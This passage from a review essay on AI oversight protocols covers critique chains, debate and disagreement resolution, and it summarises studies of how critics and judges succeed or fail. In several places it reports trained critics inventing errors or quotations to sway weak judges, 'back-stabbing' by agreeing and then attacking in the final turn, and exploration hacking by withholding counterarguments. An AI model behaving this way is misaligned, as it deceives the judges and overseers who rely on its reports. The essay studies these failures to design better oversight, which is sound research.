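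One likely reason is that the models' own critiques barely improved from level to level. On the mathematics problems, the larger model was right 63.3% of the time in its answers, 61.7% in its first-order critiques and 64.1% in its second-order ones. The person at the top of the chain therefore had more to read, but the content was not much better. In English with the smaller model, people's third-order verdicts were slightly less accurate than the second-order critiques they were reviewing, so accepting the model's view would have worked as well. People were nevertheless most confident in their third-order verdicts.

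With models at every level, nearly all the gain came from the first critique. Wen and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B on five benchmarks, keeping questions that a model got right sometimes but less than 70% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 25.7% for answers to 39.6% for first-order critiques. Going on to third-order critiques changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +1.3 points across the ten pairings of model and benchmark.

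Breaking the results down by input helps explain this. When one of the two texts under review was right and the other wrong, Qwen answered correctly 55.5% of the time at the first order, 55.7% at the second and 52.3% at the third, little better than choosing between them at random. When both were wrong, Qwen almost never recovered at any order. Gemma recovered in 13.6% of these cases at the first order, but only 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third. Extra levels seem to have made a shared mistake harder to overturn.

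The May 2025 version of the paper gives more prominence to a different model experiment, which had a more encouraging result. One model solves mathematics problems and criticises its own work up to some order, and another model then gives the final critique. The verdicts from these final critiques train a reward model, which picks a correct solution from several new ones. When the final critic had 7 billion parameters and the supervised model was larger, higher-order critiques generally worked better than lower-order ones. When the final critic was the stronger model, it did better criticising the answers directly. Wen and colleagues suggest that a weak model's self-criticism can mislead a stronger judge.

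This result is closer to the oversight problem, where the judge is the weaker party. It suggests that the value of a chain depends on who writes it as well as how many levels it has. These models all date from 2024, so current models may not fail as critics in the same way.

### Before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues' October 2026 study tested debate and consultancy but not a critique chain. Unlike Wen and colleagues, they measured what each judge believed beforehand. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, speaking simultaneously, with at most 100 words per turn.

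Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one case. They chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the exchange. About half the judges were meant to start with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

After a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). After a consultancy, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). This is decent evidence that hearing an opponent helps people correct themselves, but the debate group started ten points lower and finished only nine points ahead. Guessing between the two statements gives 50%, so a debate of up to 600 words brought people from below chance to somewhat above it.

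Judges' confidence was more informative in debate than in the critique chains. Judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right, and those who started out less confident benefited more from the debate. A developer could therefore give more weight to confident verdicts. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best human result in the study.

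Another experiment tested whether a debate corrects the belief behind the mistake. Judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transferred, but they report a p-value of 1.0, so the increase is hardly evidence of transfer.

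Model judges did not benefit consistently. When not told to adopt a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. Unlike the human judges, these two models, which the study's title describes as "weaker AI models", already knew most of the answers, so some of the difference may come from how much each judge had left to learn. Letting models vote or deliberate in groups did not significantly improve their accuracy either.

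In groups of similar model judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse groups.

### Whether the judge has to pick a winner

A judge who can't tell which expert is right might do better if the experts settle the question themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace the contest with a procedure borrowed from human mediation. Two models begin with different answers, and both have the goal of finding the right one. In each turn, a model does the following:

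1. It reads both previous arguments and looks for the "crux", the premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
2. It updates its confidence in each answer.
3. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other model's.
4. It writes a new argument.

The exchange ends when the models agree or run out of turns. The judge then reads the record and gives an answer. If the models agree, the judge only has to check their shared answer. If they still disagree, the judge should at least have a narrower question to decide.

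Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge almost always accepts an answer on which both models agree. Write T for the share of cases that end in agreement on the right answer, F for the share that end in agreement on a wrong one, and q for the judge's chance of choosing correctly when the models still disagree. Leaving out the judge's rare departures from the models' answers, accuracy is

T + q(1 − T − F)

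In a debate with fixed positions, every case ends in disagreement, so accuracy is just q. If q is the same under both protocols, resolution does better by

(1 − q)T − qF

If the judge can only guess, q is one half, and resolution wins whenever the models agree on the truth more often than on a mistake. If the judge gets 80% of disputes right, resolution wins only if the models agree on the truth more than four times as often as on a mistake. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that resolution wins when the judge is weak, if the models are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right.

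The tests used three sets of expert-level questions (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam). Judges averaged 62.1% after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate, and the largest gain in any condition was 27.5 points. Since one of the two models always started with the right answer, choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. On average, therefore, the debates didn't help the judges, and this is when the formula most favours resolution. The result shows that resolution can help judges when the questions are beyond them, but not that it would beat a debate they could follow.

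*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* proves that, when the models usually reach agreement, accuracy depends mainly on the models and only weakly on the judge. The judge's decision is easier in that case, but largely because the models have already made it. If the model with the right answer gives in, the judge sees two experts agreeing on a mistake, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". A judge who follows the consensus will then make the same mistake.

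Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest, and write that dishonest ones would make debate and resolution similarly vulnerable. Resolution seems more vulnerable, because in a fixed-position debate the judge at least hears the case for the right answer to the end.

The debate they compare against is also stricter than the 2018 game by Irving and colleagues, which lets the agents agree from the start or resign. But resigning means losing, so an agent has reason to keep arguing as long as it might still win. In disagreement resolution, a model can change its answer without penalty, whether or not it has heard a good argument.

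## What gives each speaker a reason to be honest

Disagreement resolution relies on models that are already honest. Debate has to work even with models that would lie if lying were rewarded, so its reward must make telling the truth the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues base their hope that this is possible on a single claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

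### The premises of the argument

For the claim to make a speaker honest, four things have to be true:

1. Every lie that might win has a refutation.
2. The opponent can find that refutation.
3. The opponent earns more by giving it than by staying quiet.
4. The judge recognises it as a refutation.

If these conditions all hold, an agent that lies should expect to lose. Irving and colleagues hoped that both agents would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither agent can do better by changing only its own). They also recognized that training might not settle at an equilibrium, because agents that have become honest may forget how to answer lies and then lose to the next one.

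*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out four things a developer would have to show before relying on this argument: that training has come close to an equilibrium, that a model near equilibrium makes few mistakes, that continued training keeps the error rate low once the model is in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues also raise a worry that these premises don't cover. A model might avoid trying a well-rewarded strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, an opponent in a debate might withhold counterarguments that would earn it reward, to keep people from learning about them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and write that nobody yet has a robust way to rule it out.

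The same argument can apply to a critique chain only if the chain rewards its critics. The chain that Wen and colleagues tested doesn't, so its critics are as honest as their earlier training made them.

### Whether a lie has a short refutation

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) formally defines a debate as truth-promoting if optimal play by both debaters always leads to the correct answer. It then studies a toy version in which the world is a list of features and the question depends on some of them. Each debater states an answer and reveals one feature per round. The judge updates correctly on what they reveal, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

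Kovařík and Carey's model assumes that debaters never lie about a feature, because lying gains a debater nothing if the opponent can point to the lie and the judge can then test and penalise it. A debater can still mislead by choosing which features to reveal. Kovařík and Carey prove that a debate of N rounds promotes truth on any question that depends on at most N features, because either debater could reveal all the relevant features alone.

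An honest debater can lose if the debate has too few rounds. For example, the question might be whether an odd number of five coins hidden under a cloth show heads. An honest debater can uncover all five coins in five rounds but only four in four rounds, while its opponent stalls by revealing unrelated facts. After four rounds, the last coin could still make the number of heads odd or even, so the judge is at 50%, and a debater who answered "50%" beats one who gave the right answer.

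A critic in a chain usually speaks once, much like a debater with a single round. One turn is enough to refute the prime formula, since n = 40 is a counterexample, but it may not be enough if the judge has to combine several facts to see the error. A second-order critic can't supply the missing facts if the protocol only lets it discuss the first critique. More turns would help in the coin example, but not with obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate.

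### Critics that share the author's blind spots

A refutation is useless if the critic doesn't see it. In self-play debate and self-critique, the critic is a copy of the author, and there is now considerable evidence about what copies miss.

Some of the problem comes from whether the text is presented as the model's own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models had a "blind spot", averaging 64.5%, for errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. Making the model produce a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The blind spot should matter less in both protocols, because a critic normally receives the answer as someone else's text.

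Hiding the author's identity doesn't remove the problem. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They still tended to accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the study adjusted for how lenient each verifier was. Possible reasons include that a model has the same blind spots when checking an answer as when writing it, and that it finds the style familiar.

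Using a different model as critic helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are accurate or from the same developer. If that continues, critics will become less independent as they improve.

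The benefit of a second critic depends on how much its errors overlap with the first one's. If two critics each miss 10% of errors independently, both will miss the same error 1% of the time. That share rises to about 3% if their misses have a correlation of 0.25, and to 10% if they miss the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between models judging the same claims. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation, but the models still shared some errors. Reading each model's judgment from its internal activity instead of its text reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. This was only because the internal readings were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text judgments.

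Opposed rewards give a critic a reason to search harder for errors, though they don't give it knowledge it lacks. Training may teach it to find kinds of error it used to miss, as long as the judge accepts that they are errors when the critic points them out.

### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A critic may also recognize that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance, but would struggle to explain why a particular photo doesn't show a dog.

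In 2022, Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to describe them. They had a model write two answers to a question, then picked one in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person rated how valid and serious each critique was, and they picked the answer with the milder critique. The gap is how much better the first method's picks were, so a positive gap suggests that the model can detect flaws it can't describe.

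The gap was positive for summaries and the clause puzzle, but negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. It can be negative because the second method includes an outside check, so the critic can guess at a flaw and let a person (or, on the synthetic tasks, a program) decide whether it is real. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. People made better picks when they saw eight critiques instead of one, but their picks still seemed to fall short of the model's own estimate. Some of the gap may not reflect hidden knowledge of flaws. The researchers note that the model might recognise a writer's style and know that this writer often makes mistakes.

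Saunders and colleagues used their "2-step debate" test, the earlier example with honest and misleading summaries, to see whether critiques could replace the flaw estimate altogether. The critiques never matched the estimate, and the team concluded that a naive two-step debate would probably work less well on this task than ordinary training on human ratings.

The test provides less evidence about debate than its name suggests, because nobody trained the critic against an opponent and a model's helpfulness score stood in for the judge. The summaries were also fairly easy for people to check, so errors in the human ratings may have been mostly careless ones, which average out with more data. Critiques should help more where people repeatedly make the same mistake. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the models learned only by imitation and were far weaker than current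 ones.

Recent results suggest that the gap hasn't closed. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 888 model-written proofs that expert mathematicians had marked. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When its reasons also had to agree with the experts' analysis, the figure fell to 55.1%. The average drop across the models was 12.3 points.

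This measurement differs from the 2022 one because a model that rejects a proof for a bad reason may have been lucky. Either way, the result is a problem for a critique chain, because a competent second-order critic would notice the bad reason and reject the critique, and the invalid proof would then pass under the chain's rule. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections could be reversed this way. In a debate, the critic could reply with a better reason if it had one and the rules let it change its argument.

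### Four ways to reward a critic

Even if a critic knows whether the answer is right and can explain why, what it says will depend on what earns it reward.

#### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that the answer is correct and the judge catches a false criticism with probability 0.8. A successful attack pays the critic 1, and a failed attack or a concession pays 0. Attacking earns

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

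on average, so a purely opposed critic never concedes, even when it knows that the answer is right. A better judge makes attacking less profitable, but only a perfect one makes it worthless.

A penalty F for each false criticism that the judge catches changes the payoff to

0.2 − 0.8F

This is negative if F is above 0.25, so conceding is then the better choice. If the judge caught only half of all false criticisms, F would have to be above 1 for conceding to be better.

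The penalty can also be too high. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the judge accepts a true criticism with probability 0.7 and otherwise mistakes it for a false one. An honest criticism then earns 0.7 − 0.3F on average, which is negative if F is above about 2.33, so a larger penalty would deter honest critics too. A penalty between 0.25 and 2.33 works for this judge. No penalty works if the judge accepts false criticisms as often as true ones.

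A developer could add the penalty to the author's reward, which would keep the game constant-sum. But the author would then gain by writing correct answers that look wrong, so that the critic attacks them.

*ReCrit* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind for critics that revise answers to scientific questions. The critic loses reward for turning a correct answer into a wrong one. It gets the most reward for correcting a wrong answer and a little for leaving a correct one alone. The penalty for failing to fix a wrong answer is small, because a large one might teach the critic to revise blindly.

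#### What a critic who knows the truth would do

| What earns the reward | If the answer is wrong | If the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Defeating the previous speaker | Gives the refutation most likely to win | Attacks anyway, unless a penalty makes this a bad bet |
| A critique that the judge finds helpful | Names the flaw the judge will accept most readily, serious or not | Names a trivial fault or invents one |
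| Agreement with known labels | Rejects the answer, for good or bad reasons | Accepts the answer |
| A shared reward for the judge's approval | Endorses the answer | Endorses the answer |
| A shared reward for a correct final answer | Explains the flaw so that the author can fix it | Leaves the answer alone |

Rewarding a critic for defeating the previous speaker can make the author honest, but it doesn't make the critic honest. With the judge from the illustration, an author whose reward is 1 minus the critic's has an expected reward of 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The author therefore does better by being right, even against a critic who lies whenever it helps.

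Results from Kenton and colleagues fit this account. When they told the author to give wrong final answers, training against a critic still raised its accuracy to about the same peak as without the instruction. With a weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept accepting them, but the author's accuracy improved much as before. However, a prompt is a mild test of dishonesty, and an author trained without a critic also learned to ignore the instruction to answer wrongly. The reward overrode good instructions too, because a critic told to confirm correct solutions ended up behaving like one told to attack. Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

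Rewarding each critic in a chain for defeating the previous speaker biases it toward attacking, even when that speaker is right. A second-order critic would attack a sound critique, just as a first-order critic would attack a correct answer.

Rewarding critiques that the judge finds helpful creates a different problem, because a true complaint about a clumsy sentence may earn as much reward as one about a fatal error. If the judge then counts any answer with a helpful critique as bad, good answers will fail because of trivial faults. Weighting the reward by the seriousness of the fault should help. Saunders and colleagues already had people rate critiques on a four-step scale, with each step meant to be about twice as severe as the last.

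Checking verdicts against known labels gives the critic the clearest incentive to judge correctly, but not to give correct reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines critics that choose the better of two answers, where a guess is right half the time. Even when the models chose correctly, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were flawed.

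A second-order critic is an obvious remedy, and it worked in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which multiplied the first critic's reward for a correct score by the second critic's rating of its analysis. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second critic itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. That critic had learned from expert ratings, and an untrained one may do much worse. In a small test on 49 critiques, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell good critiques from bad ones 73% of the time by reading them directly, and 92% of the time by comparing their main points with a human's critique. GPT-5 mini scored 49% and 86%.

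Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also rewarded reasons in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They multiplied the reward for a correct choice by a score for how well the critic's reasons matched human reasons. Training on choices alone had lowered the share of human reasons that the critic recovered, and the combined reward raised it from 25% to 37%. The best of the 19 existing models they tested recovered only about 40%. All these methods need labels or human critiques, which are missing for the questions where people most need help. A developer therefore has to train the critic on questions with known answers and hope that its honesty carries over to the rest.

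Rewarding both author and critic for the judge's approval turns the chain into a consultancy, as noted earlier. Rewarding both for a correct final answer removes the conflict with the truth, but may teach the critic poorly. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a critic rewarded when the author's revised answer was correct became too cautious and left many wrong answers unchanged. When the reward was five times as large for a corrected answer as for one that stayed correct, the critic too often talked the author out of correct answers. Xi and colleagues got better results by first training the critic on labels, and only then adding the reward for a good revision.

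### Whether the judge recognises the refutation

The illustration works only because its judge accepts true criticisms more often than false ones. Elasky and colleagues tested when critics help weaker model judges and identified two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Neither condition held in two of their five model pairings. Once a critic was added, those judges checked the solution for themselves much less often and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. With only five pairings, and both conditions failing together, it is hard to tell which matters more.

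Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with the true labels, on solutions from a fixed author. One critic only had to say whether each solution was correct, and it learned to do this accurately. Another was rewarded when the judge reached the true verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions and refute wrong ones. Its goal was fully honest, but it improved slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to sway or its feedback too noisy. They add that persuading the judge of the truth seems considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

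This is probably the closest recent counterpart to the 2022 gap between recognising and articulating flaws, and it suggests that part of the gap is due to the judge. Errors by the judge do the most harm in a strict critique chain, where a judge who fails to recognise a sound second-order critique rejects a correct answer.

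## Errors that nobody answers

A critique chain can return the wrong verdict even when the judge makes no mistake. This happens when the exchange contains an unrebutted error, a false statement that no later speaker challenges before the judgment. Such an error can take three forms:

- A missed flaw is an error in the answer that no critic mentions.
- A standing false criticism reports a flaw that the answer doesn't have, and later speakers fail to expose it although they had the chance.
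- A closing error is a mistake in the last critique, which nobody has a chance to expose.

A wrong answer is accepted when critics miss its flaw, and a right answer is rejected when nobody rebuts a false criticism of it. The effect of an error in the last critique depends on the length of the chain. If there is only one critic, the error is a false criticism, and a right answer is rejected. If the chain ends with a critique of the first critique, the error is to reject a sound criticism, and a wrong answer is accepted.

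### A chain in which every check succeeds

The prime formula shows how a missed flaw gets past a careful judge:

1. The author states that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n.
2. The first-order critic objects that n = 10 gives 151, which is divisible by 7.
3. The second-order critic correctly replies that 151 is not divisible by 7.
4. The judge checks the arithmetic and agrees with the second-order critic.

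Under the chain's rule, the objection fails, so the answer is accepted. But the answer is false, since n = 40 gives 41 × 41. The second-order critic and the judge were both right about the objection. The mistake is in the rule, which treats an answer as correct when a criticism of it fails. That inference is valid only if the first critic used the best criticism available.

A third-order critic wouldn't help. Its job is to find a flaw in the second-order critique, which has none, so it can only agree or make something up. Each further order goes deeper into whether 7 divides 151, which has nothing to do with the counterexample.

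In a debate, one more turn could be enough, because Bob can give the counterexample n = 40 after Alice's rebuttal and the judge can check it in one line. This helps a critic who finds the counterexample late, but only if the rules let critics change their argument, and the 2018 game's rules don't allow this.

### Getting the same effect from a chain

One option is to collect several independent critiques, critique each one separately, and pass the answer only if every criticism fails. Suppose each critic picks a whole number from 0 to 99 at random and tests the formula on it. Fourteen of these numbers are counterexamples, so a single critic finds one 14% of the time, five critics 53% of the time and twenty critics 95% of the time. But anyone testing a formula by hand is likely to start with small numbers. If all the critics do that and stop before 40, adding more critics won't reveal the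 flaw.

More critics also produce more false criticisms. If each critic has a 2% chance of making one that survives its check, twenty critics will reject about a third of all correct answers.

The other option is to have the second-order critic report omissions as well. It would then write that the objection about 151 is wrong, but that n = 40 refutes the formula. The judge has to rule on the two objections separately and can no longer settle the answer just by reversing the previous verdict. The new objection is another first-order critique, so any mistake in it is a closing error unless someone can still reply.

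The chain has an advantage over debate here. Alice would lose by mentioning n = 40 in her rebuttal, whereas a separate critic rewarded for accuracy has no incentive to hide it. Irving and colleagues considered a version of debate with new agents at every step for a similar reason, since an agent that joins at step seven has no incentive to defend a lie from step two. But the judge must then score individual statements from the middle of the exchange, which is harder than picking a winner, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

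Letting critics reject both original answers doesn't guarantee that they will find the correct one. Wen and colleagues' model critics were allowed to do this, but rarely found the correct answer when both originals were wrong.

### What silence should count as

A judge also needs a rule for claims that nobody disputes. The judge can treat them as conceded, treat them as unproven, or check them.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which it makes sense to treat silence as a concession. Two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can win at once by revealing it. If he reveals nothing, he concedes that she is telling the truth. The inference is sound because Bob can see the photograph, gains by exposing a lie and can still reveal a pixel. The same inference fails for the first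 critic of the prime formula, which doesn't mention n = 40 only because it hasn't found that counterexample.

How much a judge can learn from a critic's silence depends on how often the critic objects to wrong answers. Suppose half of all answers are wrong and the critic never objects to a right one. If the critic catches 90% of the wrong answers, an answer it doesn't object to is right about 91% of the time. If it catches half of them, the figure is about 67%. If it catches none, the figure stays at 50%, so the critic's silence gives the judge no information.

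Some reward rules also give speakers no reason to challenge each other. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a design in which two debaters each proposed an answer and were judged only on the quality of their final answers. The researchers dropped it after realising that the debaters had no incentive to engage with one another. Under such a rule, a debater who leaves a claim unanswered is not necessarily conceding it.

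Treating silence as a concession also rewards a speaker for making more claims than the opponent can answer. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) reports that many speakers in American policy debate, a competitive school and college format, read their arguments at about 300 words per minute. Kovařík and Carey describe a similar tactic in their toy model. A dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem with the true answer, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fact that resolves it. This returns the judge to their earlier view, with fewer turns left. If each problem takes several turns to resolve, the honest debater runs out of turns.

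Irving and colleagues wanted the opposite rule for debates between AI systems. To win, an agent needs to refute only one of its opponent's arguments and can ignore the others without penalty. This keeps the debate on a single line of argument, but it penalizes a critic who mixes good points with bad ones. Suppose the critic lists both n = 10 and n = 40 as counterexamples. Alice disproves the claim about n = 10 and wins, so the false formula passes even though the critic also gave the judge a valid counterexample, n = 40. Irving and colleagues expected that human judges might find this rule unintuitive and keep believing the unanswered point, which is correct in this example.

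The rule assumes that critics drop points they can't defend, and current models don't always do that. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), critics ran with their private reasoning turned off to save money. They often went through several supposed flaws, realising that each wasn't real, before settling on a genuine one. The researchers write that the judge would be very suspicious of the critics by then.

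If the judge treats undisputed claims as unproven, a criticism that nobody disputes doesn't defeat an answer, whether the criticism is true or false, so many cases end without a decision. Irving and colleagues discuss a related problem with agents that plead ignorance. They would let an agent win by arguing that a question can't be settled, but only if it can justify this against an opponent who tries to settle it. Without that condition, pleading ignorance would win every debate.

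The remaining rule is that the judge checks whatever nobody has answered. This works well for criticisms that come with evidence, since the judge can divide 151 by 7 in a few seconds. The rule works badly for the answer itself, because the judge needed help with checking the formula for every n.

| An unanswered claim counts as | Missed flaw | Standing false criticism | Closing error |
|---|---|---|---|
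| Conceded | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through, although nobody could have objected |
| Unproven | The answer stays open | Has no effect, but neither does a true criticism | Has no effect, but neither does a sound last critique |
| To be checked by the judge | Gets through unless the judge finds it unaided | Caught if the judge can test the evidence | Caught if the judge can test the evidence |

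No single rule handles all three errors, but a chain can use different rules for different claims. It seems best for the judge to check any unanswered criticism and to treat the answer as unproven except on the points that critics tested. The results of Elasky and colleagues support checking unanswered criticism, since critics helped only when the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to verify.

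### The advantage of speaking last

If a debate opens with the author's answer and the two sides alternate, the critic speaks last when the number of turns is even, and the author speaks last when it is odd. Adding a turn gives the advantage of speaking last to the other side. In a critique chain, the number of texts likewise determines which way an error in the last text pushes the verdict. With an even number of texts, the last one attacks the answer, and with an odd number it usually defends it.

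Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater who knows no reply is coming can get away with much bolder claims. Even in their model, where debaters can't lie about the facts they reveal, speaking second is never a disadvantage under optimal play, because the second debater chooses each fact after seeing the opponent's choice.

They use this to build a test. Suppose one debater wants the judge to end with a high probability and the other wants a low one. If the judge ends at 70% when the first debater speaks last and at 30% when the second does, at least one result must be off by 20 points or more. A large change when the order is reversed is therefore a sign that the debate isn't tracking the truth. The absence of a change proves little, because the judge can be wrong in both orders. In the earlier puzzle with five hidden coins and only four rounds, the judge ends at 50% either way and is wrong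 both times.

The handwritten-digit experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how commitments can limit the advantage of moving last. The table gives the honest player's win rate by turn order, and the player who moved second also moved last.

| Pixels shown | Must the liar name a digit first? | Honest player moves first | Honest player moves second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
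| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Moving second gave an advantage of 14 to 17 points when the liar could adapt its story during the game, but only about 3 points when it had to commit to one in advance. If this carries over to arguments in words, a critic that has to state its full case early should gain much less from having the last turn.

The evidence on which speaker benefits in debates between language models is mixed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. These questions have no agreed answers, so the result concerns persuasion, not accuracy.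 Carro and colleagues still used simultaneous turns in their 2026 experiments with human judges because of it.

Human judges may instead favour the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they picked the right side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was larger, 75% against 32%, in debates where the researchers had not deliberately added bias, though there were only 72 such judgments. Kovařík and Carey had noted that anchoring, the tendency to stick close to whatever one hears first, might favour the first speaker in real debates.

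If the author always opens, this would mean human judges tend to favour the answer, right or wrong, and model judges tend to favour the critic. A developer can't correct for the order without knowing which bias the judge has. Irving and colleagues suggest having both agents speak at once, running the debate twice with the order reversed, or giving one side bonus points, as Go does for the second player. Running it twice doubles what the judge must read, and bonus points require a judge who gives scores instead of just naming a winner.

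### Critics that save their attack for the last turn

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use the last turn strategically. Wells and colleagues (2026), in a study Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. They call their format propose-critique-decide. In the two-turn version, the proposer gives a solution, the critic responds and the judge decides whether the solution is valid. The four-turn version adds a rebuttal by the proposer and a final response by the critic, so the critic has the last turn in both versions.

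The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. With this judge, both versions of debate made the proposer's solutions more accurate than training without a critic did, but less accurate than training on the true answers. With a copy of the Qwen model as judge, the methods performed about the same, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong almost perfectly. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had tuned the debate prompts more than the baseline's, so the ranking is tentative.

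In the four-turn runs, both judges increasingly rejected correct solutions, the weaker one abruptly after about 50 training steps and the stronger one more gradually. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the four-turn version it also learned to agree with the solution at first, then call it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab". It produces a closing error and makes the critic's earlier agreement worthless as evidence, because what looks like a concession was made only to gain an advantage later.

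The solutions improved even while the judge was rejecting more of the good ones. Wells and colleagues suggest that the proposer still did best by giving the best solution it could, even if the judge would probably reject it. Their training method helps explain this, because the algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average of the proposer's eight attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, right solutions still score above average, even though most are rejected. The proposer stops learning only when the judge treats right and wrong solutions alike.

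Whether such a critic is acceptable therefore depends on the debate's purpose. Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer once training is over, so they mostly don't mind what the critic does as long as that answer improves. What the critic does matters in a critique chain that decides whether to accept a particular answer, because the chain's verdict is the output being used.

Wells and colleagues blame two features of their game: the critic gains whenever the judge rejects the solution, with no separate incentive to be honest, and it always speaks last. They suggest penalizing a critic heavily when the proposer can show that its criticism is false, and making closing statements simultaneous. They hadn't tested either remedy when they published the results, and they were unsure whether such patches would produce a robust protocol or only lead to subtler failures.

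The penalty has the limits worked out earlier for imperfect judges. It also needs another turn, because Alice can't show that a criticism is false if Bob makes it after she has finished speaking.

The other remedy has a partial precedent in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which trained debaters to take every turn simultaneously. But it assigned them opposite answers to reading-comprehension questions, so it doesn't show whether simultaneous closing statements would stop a critic from agreeing first and attacking later. Simultaneous statements prevent Bob from tailoring his attack to Alice's closing words, but both can still save their best argument for the end, when nobody can answer it.

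A simpler change is to give the author the last word. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge and let the critic speak last, the critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Once the author had a rebuttal, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, but the author started using capital letters, bold type and accusations against the critic. Arcadia Alignment found a clearer case of the author gaining too much from a rebuttal, which raised the author's win rate on formal mathematical proofs but lowered its accuracy.

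In competitive policy debate, each speaker gives a long opening speech and later a shorter rebuttal, which may not introduce new arguments. The side that proposes a change speaks first and last. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends these rules as a defence against last-turn attacks. If the judge enforced them, they would stop a back-stab, but they would also stop Bob from naming n = 40 after a bad start with n = 10. Any ban on late arguments has this drawback, because the judge can't know whether a critic was hiding an argument or had only just found it.

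In a comment on that post, Ethan Elasky, who works on AI debate, suggests a less rigid version. Both sides would have to set out their full case in their first speech, and could add an argument later only in direct response to something new. Elasky also describes an idea from 2020 work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in which either debater can give up a little reward to get another round. If Bob ends with an obviously false claim, Alice can use the extra round to refute it. A closing error would then go unanswered only if the opponent missed it or thought that correcting it wasn't worth the lost reward.

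## Claims that an answer has no flaw

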